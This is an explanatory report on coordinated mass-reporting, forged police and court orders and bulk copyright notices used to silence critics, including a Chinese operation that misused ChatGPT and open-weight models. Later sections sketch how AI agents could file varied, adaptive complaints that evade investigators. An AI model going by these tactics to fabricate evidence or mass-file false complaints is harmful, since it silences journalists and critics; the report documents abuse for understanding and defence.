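The most detailed description of a state-linked mass-reporting operation comes from someone who seems to have helped run it. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had been asking ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against foreign adversaries and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. Lyngaas compares the user's chats to a diary in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*.

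OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports what the user wrote and what investigators could match to online activity. The user claimed in one draft that 300 operators were at work in their province, and mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere in China in other updates. OpenAI inferred that the operation had thousands of fake accounts and at least hundreds of staff. The user referred to more than 100 tactics, including hacked livestreams, pressure on dissidents' families and forged US county court documents.

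Another tactic was to report dissidents' accounts for fabricated violations, sometimes with fake evidence. On one occasion the user suggested that some of the reports included AI-generated "screenshots". A platform can check a screenshot of a public post against its own records, but not a screenshot of a supposed conversation on another service. Nobody outside the platforms knows whether the screenshots persuaded a reviewer. The user also claimed that operators targeting a pro-Taiwan account on X had used over 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments, send terrorist images by direct message and file fake reports.

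The user described the campaign against Hui Bo, a Chinese dissident on X, in more detail. Operators supposedly posted abusive replies to his posts, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of reports that his replies broke X's rules. The aim was to make X's automated systems downgrade his account, and the user claimed that this had worked. Operators also said they had made dozens of accounts resembling Hui's so that people searching for him would find the copies.

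OpenAI confirmed two parts of this. On November 29, 2025, X was showing a restriction warning on Hui's account, and a search for his name returned other accounts using his name and picture but not his real one. Investigators also found five Bluesky accounts that appeared to impersonate him, all created on December 5, 2024. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether or how anyone had sent the reports. The restriction is consistent with the user's story, but X could have imposed it for another reason, and only X has the records that would show why.

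If the story is true, some of the reports may even have been accurate. A man who has spent an evening replying to abuse may write something that breaks the rules. A reviewer who sees his reply without the posts that provoked it will find a violation, however carefully they check. This makes the tactic harder to counter than reporting fabricated violations. X would need to examine who started the argument and who sent the reports.

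In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the human-rights situation in Inner Mongolia and became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, which included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents. At the end of October, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's model. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* adds that the operation probably used locally hosted Chinese models.

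The status reports do describe systematic use of such models. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't ban an account or read the prompts. The user said teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, a program that recognises objects in images. OpenAI couldn't verify this. It lists the models' uses as monitoring, profiling, translation, writing content and internal paperwork, but not sending reports to platforms, so the AI-made screenshots are the clearest link between AI and mass reporting in this case.

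CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out that the evidence comes from a single account. Officials who write status reports for their superiors also have an incentive to exaggerate. But some of the user's more unusual claims were corroborated. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that such material was spreading online. The user also recorded failures, writing that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi within days, and that fewer than 150 of the more than 50,000 posts the user's unit had made on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments.

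Low engagement matters less for mass reporting than for propaganda, because a report only has to reach the platform. In some drafts, the user claimed that operations had taken down dissidents' accounts or made people stop posting. But on November 30, 2025, the X accounts of Hui and the pro-Taiwan user were still active, as was that of Li Ying, another dissident whom the operators described harassing.

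### Earlier campaigns in Vietnam and Azerbaijan

Critics of Vietnam's government faced mass reporting before ChatGPT existed. Pearson reports in *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists* that in July 2021 Facebook removed a group called E47, which had mobilised its members to report posts they disliked. That December, the company announced that it had removed a separate Vietnamese network whose members had filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against activists and other public critics of the government.

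The Vietnamese network relied mainly on real people's accounts and duplicates of them, so a filter that detected only bots would have missed much of the network. Some members posed as the activists they were attacking and then reported the genuine accounts as impostors. According to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*, Hanoi said the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements. That claim is hard to reconcile with Meta's finding that the accounts were used to attack the government's critics.

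Attackers also used impersonation in Azerbaijan. In March 2021, several fake pages used the name of the blogger Mehman Huseynov's Sancaq TV and reported the real page as the fake, according to Az-Netwatch, a group that documents internet censorship there. A year later, attackers sent Facebook a copy of Huseynov's identity document to claim ownership of another of his pages. They then filed identical complaints against every page he ran, and Facebook blocked all his accounts. Checking identity documents does not stop impersonators who have a copy of the victim's document.

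Azad Söz, an Azerbaijani outlet that investigated the state oil company, reported in 2022 that trolls were searching its archive for old images to report in bulk. TikTok closed Azad Söz's account that May. During border clashes in September, Facebook suspended the outlet's founder, Tural Sadiqli, and the activist Giyas Ibrahim, whose profile was unavailable for six days. Az-Netwatch attributes both suspensions to mass false reports.

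More recent attacks in Azerbaijan have often used copyright complaints instead, which Az-Netwatch thinks carry the heaviest automatic penalties and get the weakest checks. In August 2026 Meta blocked the Instagram pages of Abzas Media and Toplum TV, two exiled outlets, after a series of such complaints. Several of the complaints against Abzas Media used different names but the same email address. The outlets couldn't find out who had organised the complaints. They asked Meta to stop handling each one separately and treat them together as one possible attack.

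### Paid bans

Sellers of account removals recently documented by journalists also use copyright complaints. After YouTube removed the channel of the Georgian outlet Monitori, a Monitori reporter posed as a customer and wrote to one of the complainants. He asked for a link to the channel so that he could name a price. He said that he worked from India and got his clients through referrals. When the reporter revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw the complaints for $380 per video.

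According to OCCRP, he told her he didn't know who had ordered the takedown because another "vendor" had brought him the job. If that's true, he couldn't identify the client even if he cooperated fully. YouTube restored the channel. Facebook had meanwhile taken down Monitori's page over another false copyright claim, and restored it after the outlet objected.

A similar payment may have prompted some of the removals in Albania, where protests against a luxury resort on a protected coast began in May 2026 and grew into a wider movement against corruption. By the end of August, Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, had confirmed dozens of cases of removed posts and disabled accounts linked to the protests. Most appeared to involve coordinated copyright reports. According to Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution*,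 one person who filed reports admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down multiple accounts. CEETV, a television trade publication, cautions that this doesn't establish who paid. It also cites technology experts who told the reporting network BIRN that platforms may act faster on copyright complaints than on some other reports, which would give people who sell takedowns a good reason to prefer them.

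Meta acknowledged on September 4 that it had wrongly removed some of the Albanian accounts, and it restored some of them. The SafeJournalists Network complains in *Meta must urgently clarify recent restrictions affecting media and public-interest accounts* that the company didn't disclose how many accounts it had removed, why the errors happened, or whether coordinated reports had contributed. On September 5, Euronews Albania's Instagram account and the Facebook page of Citizens.al, which had covered the protests, also became inaccessible. Nobody has shown that those two cases had the same cause as the earlier ones.

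Albania's Media and Information Agency denied in *Qeveria nuk ka asnjë rol dhe kapacitet teknik për çaktivizimin apo kufizimin* that the government had any role in the restrictions or the technical capacity to impose them. Press-freedom groups haven't accused the government of organising them. The European Federation of Journalists warns in *Social media platforms must protect media and public-interest accounts from coordinated manipulation* against blaming political or state actors without independently verified evidence.

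### Attacks with fake followers

In Serbia, attackers seem to have found a way to get accounts suspended without accusing the target of anything. Platforms penalise accounts that inflate their popularity with fake followers. From November 2025, Instagram accounts belonging to student protesters, and later to journalists and opposition figures, suddenly gained thousands of followers they hadn't asked for. Instagram suspended many of the accounts. Global Voices' *Similar type of bot attacks target Instagram profiles of Serbian student movement* (2025) describes almost simultaneous attacks on independent media in North Macedonia.

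SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, collected testimony from 20 users whose accounts Instagram had suspended. Attacks typically started on Friday evenings, probably to delay any response. In mid-January 2026, Instagram suspended about 20 accounts, including those of the news outlets Radar and Nova. After another surge a week later, Nova's statistics showed as many as a third of its followers in India. Most users eventually reached a human reviewer and then quickly got their accounts back, but almost none received a clear explanation.

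The pattern has exceptions. Instagram suspended the election-monitoring group CRTA without any surge in followers, while the outlet Zoomer had a surge and kept its account. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram Sabotage* (2026) therefore treats automatic suspension for fake followers as the likely mechanism but says that no one has conclusively documented it. The European Federation of Journalists has since stated more firmly that bot activity and malicious reporting both contributed to the Serbian suspensions. Attackers may have used both, with the fake followers serving as evidence for the reports. ARTICLE 19's *Serbia* counts at least 12 coordinated bot attacks on media accounts between January 8 and 30.

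### Different political sides

The governments whose critics appear in these cases differ widely in ideology. Vietnam's and China's are communist, Albania's is Socialist and Serbia's is right-leaning populist. But most of the evidence comes from press-freedom groups and platform investigators, who look mainly for attacks on journalists and activists. Their records would be less likely to include a pro-government commentator who lost an account after opponents organised mass reports.

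In the United States, people on different political sides believe that platforms single them out. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites research in which conservatives, transgender users and African-American users all experienced more moderation than others. The cause could be biased rules, more hostile reports or more violations, and it may differ between groups. A higher removal rate doesn't by itself show that a mass-reporting campaign took place.

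A single well-timed suspension doesn't prove mass reporting. On October 17, 2026, Instagram shut down the account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, for several hours during a nationwide day of action. Meta blamed an error by its automated systems. *Tell Meta*, a petition from the advocacy group Free Press, presents the shutdown as part of a pattern of giving in to the Trump administration. The petition offers no evidence that mass reports caused the shutdown, and an automated error could affect a conservative group's account in the same way.

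Organised reporting by either side can also be justified. Meta's rule on mass reporting covers only reports meant to get something taken down incorrectly, so a group whose members all report a real death threat isn't breaking it. In the Oversight Board case, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted images with a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta reviewed them only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. If a platform dismissed every burst of similar reports as an attack, people without such contacts would find it even harder to get help.

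## How are forged orders and complaints to web hosts used?

Someone who forges a police or court order doesn't have to persuade the platform that a post breaks a rule, as someone who reports the post would, because a real order would mean that an official had already settled the question. Platform staff rarely know enough about a foreign country's law to argue with a senior police officer. If the company defies a genuine order, it can also lose its legal protection and, in some countries, expose its local employees to prosecution. That leaves staff to check whether the order is genuine, sometimes within a few hours.

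Removals based on police demands can also be harder to reverse. The Reporters' Collective's *The Two Faces of AAP* says its reporters asked Meta about five missing pages run by journalists in the Indian state of Punjab. Meta restored four pages that had faced copyright claims and admitted an error, but the fifth stayed down because of a legal demand from the Punjab police. Although nothing suggests that this demand was fake, the contrast helps explain why a forger would want to impersonate a police officer.

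### The Delhi Police impostor

On October 29, 2026, two Indian digital-rights organisations, the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) and the Software Freedom Law Center, India (SFLC.in), received a legal notice that appeared to come from the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist group from which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party emerged. The Indian operator of GeoBlockedIndia, an account on X, received it too. All three document online censorship. According to Newslaundry's *Delhi Police seeks to silence digital rights groups IFF, SFLC on X* (2026), the notice told them to stop opposing government blocking orders, stop publishing details of blocked posts, and agree to this in writing within seven days. IFF and SFLC.in posted about the notice on October 30.

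Someone then sent X two takedown requests in the name of a special commissioner of the Delhi Police. The first arrived at 8.06 pm on Saturday, October 31, and was for the removal of the two groups' posts about the legal notice, on the ground that they defamed the RSS. The second arrived at 8.51 am on Monday and listed 40 web addresses, for 37 posts and the entire accounts of IFF, SFLC.in and GeoBlockedIndia. Some of the posts were by 16 other users who had commented on the dispute. The second request also cited Indian rules that give platforms three hours to act on a lawful notice.

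X let both deadlines pass. According to Reuters' *X says police order demanding removal of Indian free-speech groups' accounts was fake* (2026), X received the requests through its online reporting form and forwarded them to the affected users on November 3 without having established that they were fake. The first deadline had expired more than two days earlier. X later told the Delhi High Court that it had taken no action against IFF or SFLC.in in response to the requests. That statement doesn't establish what happened to the posts by the 16 other users.

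X hasn't publicly explained why it missed the deadlines. Its staff may have doubted the requests, or they may have been slow. X has fought Indian blocking orders in court before, so a smaller company less willing to go to court might well have complied.

Forwarding the requests gave the targets a chance to defend themselves, which Google's delisting process doesn't always do. But it also made the forgeries more convincing, since they now came from X. Newslaundry and the targets reported them as genuine on November 3. In a statement that day, SFLC.in (2026) condemned takedown requests "issued by the Delhi Police" for 42 web addresses and objected that nobody had disclosed a court order. Amnesty and India's main opposition party also contested the requests' legality.

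The requests relied on criminal defamation, which Indian police cannot investigate without a magistrate's order. This was a clue that the requests were forged, but the two groups took it as evidence that the police had exceeded their powers, which was reasonable at the time. Legal errors are weak evidence of forgery, because a real police force can send an unlawful order and a careful forger can cite the law correctly.

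SFLC.in tried to find out whether the requests were real, according to its court petition, which Jha describes in *Imposter misused Delhi Police name to get IFF, SFLC handles blocked*. Emails to the addresses given in the notices bounced. X gave no official response, and a Delhi Police unit that SFLC.in contacted had not confirmed or denied anything by the time SFLC.in filed the petition.

IFF and SFLC.in went to the Delhi High Court on November 5. At the hearing the next day, X's lawyer said an internal investigation had found that the sender was an impostor and that X had complained to the police. He promised that the two groups' accounts would stay up, and the judge closed the case.

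The original legal notice also looks like a hoax. Newslaundry's *Impostor posing as Delhi Police sought takedown of IFF, SFLC accounts* (2026) reports, citing the news site Scroll, that the notice came from an email address probably created six hours earlier. Several people associated with the RSS denied that the organisation had sent the notice. A police official told Scroll that the requests to X came from a fake address imitating an official police account.

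The Delhi Police have since opened a forgery and impersonation case against unidentified people, according to Rediff's *Delhi Police Files FIR For Impersonation, Forgery In X Account Blocking Bid* (2026). The requests were plainly meant to remove the accounts of critics of censorship, but the motive is less certain. An RSS sympathiser might have wanted to silence the groups, or someone hostile to the RSS or the police could have expected the uproar that followed, in which the public spent three days blaming the police for requests they hadn't sent.

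### Checking an order within three hours

India cut its deadline for acting on official takedown notices from 36 hours to three in February 2026. Mishra (2026) reports in *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* that officials sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses for removal between March and July. State governments sent the 244,000 in the headline (a lakh is 100,000). The full 298,000 average about 1,950 addresses a day across all platforms, or more than 240 every three hours. There must have been fewer orders than addresses, because one order can list dozens of addresses, as the second Delhi forgery did.

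A reviewer would also have to recognise many different senders. Meta receives Indian requests from two ministries, a national cybercrime centre and state police forces. SFLC.in, a legal organisation, could not get an answer from the Delhi Police about one forgery within two days. A moderator with a Saturday-evening deadline would have been unlikely to get a faster answer through the same channels. An order that arrives through a verified government account would be easier to trust than one submitted through a web form.

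Some genuine orders need a quick response. Even a three-hour delay can be harmful when someone is spreading intimate images. The Indian government attributes most takedowns over the past two years to financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. SFLC.in analysed removals after a youth protest in May 2026 and found that most of the material was political. Both could be right, since the government was describing a much longer period. If a platform delays every order to check for forgeries, some dangerous material will stay up, but if it complies with every order immediately, it will eventually act on a forged one.

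If a platform accepted a forged order against a widely shared video, its software could also remove copies that the forger had never listed. India's revised rules require platforms to block identical copies of material they have already flagged. Fathima Zahra H reports in *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,400 in the previous six months. Meta attributes most of the increase to automated compliance and says individual orders did not rise as much.

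People whose posts are restricted might not find out why. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Raman Kumar, an Instagram user in Delhi who had criticised the Modi government, could no longer reach an audience with a video about women's political representation. Nobody told him who had ordered the restriction, and he had no way to appeal. A film critic on X did learn that a ministry had asked for his satirical post to be blocked. The reporters filed a freedom-of-information request about notices sent through Sahyog, a government portal for takedown demands, and got no reply.

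There is no evidence that a forgery caused Kumar's restriction, but if one had, he would have had no order to show a lawyer and no sender to question. The Delhi forgeries came to light because X forwarded them to two organisations that could get a High Court hearing within three days. Forged orders that succeed against people with fewer resources are much less likely to become public, so the known cases probably overstate how often forgers get caught.

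### Fake court orders sent to Google

People were forging official papers to get material removed long before India shortened its deadline. In 2016 Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, used the Lumen archive to study court orders that people had submitted to Google over four years. According to Harvard Law School's summary, nearly 200 of the 700 orders were highly suspect, and 80 of those, or about 11% of all the orders, were confirmed forgeries.

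American law generally shields search engines from liability for defamatory pages in their results, so an accusation of libel alone gives Google little legal reason to delist a page. But Google has often delisted pages voluntarily after a court found them defamatory, which gave people a reason to forge court orders.

Amateurs made some of the forgeries by using image-editing software to change the names on real court documents. Others came from a company whose whole business was producing fake orders. The Texas attorney general later prosecuted the company because of Volokh's research.

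A call to the court clerk would expose most forgeries of this kind, since the court would have no record of the case or would have different names on file. It would not expose a genuine order obtained by deceiving a judge. A complainant can sue an invented author and have a false admission of libel promptly filed in that author's name. The judge, hearing no objection, may then sign the order. The critic who wrote the page may never learn of the lawsuit.

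Volokh's figures show that forged orders were more than a rare oddity at Google. They don't show how many of the forgeries worked or how many targeted journalists, and a rate for American-style court orders in the 2010s can't be used to estimate how many police requests in India are fake today.

More recent attempts include the use of forged US county court documents, described in OpenAI's report on the Chinese "cyber special operations". A sender can also exaggerate a real ruling. EFF describes a campaign in which senders presented a limited, preliminary Indian ruling to publishers around the world as though it required them to delete stories about the hacking business of Appin Technology and its co-founder. EFF represents two of the news organisations involved, so it isn't neutral. In a case like this, someone would have to read the order and work out whom it binds, as well as check that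 it exists.

Some impostors pretend to be the platform and write directly to the publisher. After one news outlet published an article criticising Modi for posing with an endangered parrot at Vantara, an animal centre in India, it received emails from "Google Legal Support" and a supposed Delhi law firm demanding that it remove or change the story within 48 hours. Google's Brazilian office confirmed that the Google email was fake, according to The Wire's *Bogus Law Firm and Fake Google Notices*, and the law firm's website has disappeared. This approach avoids the platform's reviewers and relies on frightening an editor into deleting an accurate story.

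### Complaints that can take down a whole site

A website depends on a web host to store its files, a domain registrar to manage its name, and a DNS provider to translate that name into the numerical address a browser needs. A social media platform can remove a single post, but a registrar has no access to individual pages and can only disable the whole domain name or leave it working. A host may be able to remove one file, but if the customer controls the server, the host may have to choose between waiting for the customer to act and disconnecting the whole server.

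Critics who run their own websites avoid the platforms' rules but depend on companies with less precise ways to remove content. Many of these companies charge a customer a few dollars a year, which doesn't pay for much legal review of complaints.

Governments have also used genuine orders this way against critics. In 2020 the Delhi Police sought to block the entire website of the Indian branch of Fridays for Future, the climate movement associated with Greta Thunberg. Its supporters had used the site to send large numbers of emails to the environment minister opposing a proposed law. The police compared the emails to an "email bomb" attack, and their first notice cited India's anti-terrorism law. HuffPost India reported that they sent and withdrew two notices within ten days. An impostor who copied such a notice would be repeating a request the police had actually made.

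In December 2024, a complaint about one user's page took down the domain of itch.io, a marketplace for independent video games, for several hours. Hundreds of thousands of games were unreachable at their usual address. The complaint came from BrandShield, a company that sells AI-based brand-protection software and was working for the toy maker Funko. It had objected to a page about the video game *Funko Fusion*.

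Itch.io said that BrandShield reported the page to both the host and the registrar as phishing, meaning a fake page meant to steal people's information. Itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, said he removed the page and told both companies. The host closed the matter, but the registrar disabled the domain anyway. Corcoran suspected that an automated system had disabled it because nobody had read his reply. Funko and BrandShield said they had asked for the removal of only the page, not the whole site.

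Even if Funko and BrandShield were right, the registrar's action affected everyone who sold games on itch.io. Neither company was trying to silence a critic, and Funko had a real brand to protect. But someone who wanted to silence a critic could make the same sort of complaint against a small news site, which would probably have more trouble getting the registrar's attention than a marketplace with a large, angry following.

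Complainants can also pressure companies that have no business relationship with the site. AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software, runs a DNS service that can stop its users from reaching a domain. In 2025 it received complaints demanding that it block Archive.today, which stores copies of web pages. The complaints, sent in the name of a French group called Web Abuse Association Defense, alleged that Archive.today had refused to remove child sexual abuse material.

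AdGuard contacted Archive.today about the pages. Archive.today removed them and said it had not received the earlier requests the group described. AdGuard then looked into the group, found its behaviour suspicious, and published an account of the affair that November.

The accusation put AdGuard in a difficult position. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, and dismissing a true report leaves abused children exposed. But removing the particular pages dealt with the alleged harm, and blocking the whole domain would also have cut AdGuard's users off from every other page in the archive. Those pages include news articles that publishers have since changed or deleted, so people embarrassed by old reporting have a reason to want the archive gone. Publishers have a commercial reason, because readers use the archive to get around paywalls. Nobody has shown that either motive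 lay behind the complaints.

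## What has AI changed in the writing and sending of notices?

Copyright owners were sending takedown notices in bulk long before language models could write a convincing letter. A typical bot searched for a film title, pasted the resulting web addresses into a fixed text and submitted it. It could not distinguish a pirated copy from a page that only mentioned the film. Techdirt's *Another Entity Thinks A Random Bundle Of URLs Is A Legitimate DMCA* (2016) describes sloppy algorithms that produced notices against rights holders' own websites, listings on the film database IMDb and critics' reviews. Bots could therefore already threaten a hostile review, even when nobody intended to silence the reviewer.

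Hosts that checked such notices rejected most of them. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, rejected 78% of the 9,273 notices it processed in the first half of 2017, according to TorrentFreak's *WordPress Reports Surge in 'Piracy' Takedown Notices, Rejects 78%*. TorrentFreak's *WordPress Rejected 83% of all DMCA Takedown Notices Last Year* reports that the company rejected 83% of 18,594 notices in a year when the number of notices rose by more than 50%, often because the senders' automated processes were inaccurate.

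Dishonest senders didn't need AI to send notices in bulk either. In 2023 Google sued two men who had used 65 Google accounts to file notices against hundreds of thousands of web addresses, and won after they failed to appear in court. Search Engine Journal's *Why Google's DMCA Crisis Is Bad And Will Only Get Worse* (2026), which recounts the case, doesn't mention AI, and neither does Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* for the second half of 2024. In those six months Automattic received 13,554 trademark notices about gambling spam, many of them duplicates, and 129 about anything else.

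Finding links, filling in forms and sending notices in bulk are therefore old practices. AI has changed what a sender can put in a notice and how much of the work still needs a person.

### Fluent text, invented evidence and unfamiliar forms

A language model can write a complaint in the recipient's language and in the style of a lawyer. TechRadar's *Criminals are using AI-generated fake copyright violation threats* describes research by the security company Cofense into attackers who pose as law firms and use machine translation and AI tools to send copyright threats in several languages. These attackers want the recipient to install malware rather than remove content, but their letters could be adapted into complaints to web hosts abroad.

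Better writing probably matters less for copyright notices than one might expect, because Section 512 requires certain items of information, not a persuasive argument. Google delisted Press Gazette's investigation over a notice that named an unrelated article as the original. Some removal tools require no argument at all. In August 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, anonymous attackers exploited a bug in Google's public URL removal tool to remove live pages from search results, including more than 400 articles from one site.

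Fluent text could matter more when a reviewer has to weigh a legal argument. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) says that lawyers and private individuals have cited two European laws, the Digital Services Act and the data-protection law GDPR, to demand the removal of posts they consider defamatory. To judge such a demand, a reviewer must separate fact from opinion and often know something about the dispute. A person with no legal training can now use a chatbot to write a demand that looks like a lawyer's. Automattic says it routinely resists demands that threaten free expression, and it doesn't attribute any of them to AI.

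AI also helps honest people. A photographer who doesn't write English can now use it to send a proper notice to an American host, and a journalist who can't afford a lawyer can get its help with a counter-notice.

Senders can also use language models and image generators to fabricate evidence, as the Chinese operators did with AI-generated screenshots of supposed violations. They could fabricate the supposed original article too. A backdated copy reproduces the real article's text, so a reviewer who finds the true dates can tell who copied whom. A sender could instead have a model write a different article about the same facts, then accuse the journalist of paraphrasing it. That accusation would be harder to check by comparing the two pages, but it would also be a weaker legal claim, because copyright protects the way a writer expresses facts and not the facts themselves. Domain records and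 web archives would also still show when the site appeared, which could expose the false date. No well-documented case of such a fabricated original has come to light.

AI agents could save the most labour. Programmers had to adapt older bots to each website's form, and a bot might stop working when the form changed. An agent can read an unfamiliar form, pick a category, write the explanation and answer a follow-up email. One person could use agents to complain about an article to a search engine, a video platform, a host and a registrar in one afternoon. OpenAI inferred that the Chinese "cyber special operations" had at least hundreds of staff, and agents could take over work such as filling in forms from them. Account requirements and identity checks would still slow an agent down, and its operator would need some way around them.

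### Why varied wording matters

Investigators have often traced campaigns through repeated phrases, as Dan Neidle did with the notices against Tax Policy Associates. A sender with a language model can word each notice differently, so that searching for a phrase from one doesn't find the others. Investigators would still have other clues, such as the choice of target, a reused email address or the time of sending, since a burst of complaints against one article would look suspicious however they were worded.

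But investigators can't use the choice of target to connect attacks on unrelated people. Neidle's think tank, critics of a struck-off solicitor and reviewers of a financial professional had no obvious common enemy. Only the shared text linked the attacks on them, and investigators use such links to find a business that works for many clients. If the wording varied, investigators might still see that someone was attacking an article, but they would have much less chance of finding out who was selling the attacks.

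Language models also tend to reuse certain phrases, so a careless sender who uses one might only replace one set of repeated phrases with another. These phrases might suggest which model wrote a notice, but they would be poor evidence of who sent it because many honest people use the same models.

### Enforcity's notices to WordPress.com

The clearest public example of bulk AI-generated notices comes from Automattic. In the second half of 2025, the company processed 2,431 copyright notices directed at WordPress.com, 20% more than a year earlier, and rejected 86% outright. One sender, Enforcity, sent 838 of the notices (34%), and Automattic could not act on any of them.

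Enforcity sells what it calls AI-driven copyright protection, from $29 a month. Many of its intended customers are performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for sexual content. They need such a service because people often copy their paid material and post it elsewhere for free.

The notices began around August 2025. Their stated purpose was to protect OnlyFans performers, but none of the reported links led to infringing material. Some led to static pages with no content. Others opened searches for keywords the sender had filled in, which returned no results. Older bots made a similar mistake by treating a matching name as proof of infringement.

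Automattic's staff review such notices by hand to screen for abuse, so each one took time they could have spent on valid complaints. Steve Blythe, the company's head of policy and process, said Automattic contacted Enforcity several times from September onwards. Enforcity assured Automattic that it would address the problems, but it was still sending hundreds of notices in January 2026. After further contact, the notices stopped for at least a few weeks.

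Enforcity replied publicly that it was cooperating with Automattic, improving the checks on its AI, and looking into whether someone had submitted some of the notices without proper authorisation. It suggested that "technical or URL-structure factors" might have made some notices unusable, but did not directly address the complaint that the material didn't exist. In its defence, the company cited a 95.6% removal rate for the links it reports to Google. The figure is Enforcity's own, and even if it is correct, it measures how often Google removed a link, not how often the claim was true.

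Enforcity raised the rejection rate less than the headline figure suggests. Automattic rejected about 2,091 of the 2,431 notices it received in late 2025. Without Enforcity's 838 notices, it would have rejected about 1,253 of the remaining 1,593, or 79%, almost the same rate as in 2017. The late 2025 total was also only about a quarter of the number for the first half of 2017. The AI service made the problem worse at WordPress.com, but most notices there were already unusable when older bots were sending them.

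The flood appears to have been motivated by fees. It was not an attack on critics, since reporting an empty page doesn't silence anyone. Automattic suspects that payment structures reward companies for submitting reports whether or not the reports are valid. Enforcity advertises a monthly subscription, which doesn't obviously pay it for each notice. But it also advertises more than 350 million removals on its website, and a company that attracts customers with such totals has a reason to send as many notices as it can.

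### What persistence can achieve

When notices take little effort to send, a sender can also keep trying. Suppose each notice against an article has a 0.8% chance of success, and so a 99.2% chance of failure, and someone sends 68 of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 68 fail is 0.992 to the power of 68, or about 58%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 42%.

The 0.8% is only an illustration, since nobody has reliably measured how often false notices succeed. At ten minutes per notice, a person would spend more than 11 hours writing and filing all 68, which might be too much trouble for someone with a minor grudge. With an AI agent, the same person might spend only a few minutes giving instructions.

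Repeated notices probably remove fewer articles than this, partly because a reviewer who has recognised one fake is more likely to reject the next, and partly because articles differ. Imagine that one article in ten is vulnerable, perhaps because it's on an obscure site, and that each notice against it has an 8% chance of success. The other nine are so plainly original that every notice against them fails. The average success rate is still 0.8% per notice, but sending 68 notices against each article would remove only about 10% of the articles at least once, instead of 42%.

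AI could make repeated attempts somewhat more independent of one another. If a person sends the same text 68 times under 68 names, a reviewer who has seen it once can reject the rest on sight. AI could vary the wording and the work supposedly copied, which would give the reviewer less to recognise. An agent could also read a rejection and change the next notice to address the stated reason. None of this would help against a platform that keeps a record of the articles it has already checked and cleared, unless the new notice raised a new claim.

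### Law firms with AI-generated lawyers

AI-generated pictures were used in copyright threats before AI-generated text was common. In 2024 Ernie Smith, who publishes the website Tedium, received a copyright notice about a photograph on his site from a law firm called Commonwealth Legal. 404 Media's *A 'Law Firm' of AI Generated Lawyers Is Sending Fake Threats* found that the firm didn't exist. It claimed an office on the fourth floor of a one-storey building, and its phone numbers were disconnected. An AI-detection expert judged that its lawyers' portraits were probably all AI-generated.

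Commonwealth Legal demanded that Smith add a link to a gadget-review website, rather than take the photograph down, because links from respected sites can raise a page's position in Google's results. The photograph came from Unsplash, a library of free images. The owner of the gadget site said he had nothing to do with the threat, but admitted he had bought links in the past.

The tactic was already at least two years old. In 2022 a blogger uncovered a similar scheme run in the name of the non-existent Arthur Davidson Law Firm. In April of that year, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the search-industry writer Barry Schwartz wrote about fake DMCA requests that used AI-generated lawyers to get links.

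The sender of such a letter could easily use it to censor by demanding an article's deletion instead of a link, as the fake Delhi law firm did over the Vantara story. The demand bypasses platforms and their reviewers, so convincing writing matters more than it does in a web form. An editor with no lawyer may look at the firm's website, see a page of professional portraits and decide that one article isn't worth a lawsuit.

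### Claims on other people's music

Two musicians' disputes in 2026 involved both AI and false copyright claims, but AI's role in the claims themselves is uncertain.

In October, Samantha Shokin found that YouTube had removed her recording of "Bre Petrunko", a traditional Bulgarian song that nobody owns. She had made the recording herself during the pandemic. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) describes the claimant, Media Nov Records, as an AI content mill with 500 YouTube channels. On its website, the company advertises automated takedowns and AI that recognises its clients' music. It also says it dates from 1996, but it was incorporated in October 2025, according to the Irish register.

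Shokin sent two counter-notices, and YouTube rejected both. In its last reply, YouTube said it was unclear whether she had a valid reason and told her to contact the copyright holder. She wrote to Media Nov and got no answer. The ten-day period in which a claimant must sue or lose the claim never began, because YouTube had not accepted either counter-notice (Novaknown, *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim*, 2026). When Gault's publication, 404 Media, contacted Media Nov, the company dropped the claim within minutes. It said the video hadn't earned money or received views, although the video had 125,000. YouTube restored it about a day later.

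Media Nov didn't say which of its works the recording allegedly matched. The claim may have been an honest software error. The company Loopmasters had been selling Shokin's voice in a sample pack, and dozens of musicians had used it in their tracks. A program that compared one of those tracks with her video would detect the same voice in both and might wrongly flag her video as the copy. Alfred Steiner, a copyright lawyer, told 404 Media that Media Nov was probably using a lot of AI to identify tracks and filing requests automatically. But he was judging from the outside, and nobody has published records showing how Media Nov prepared this claim.

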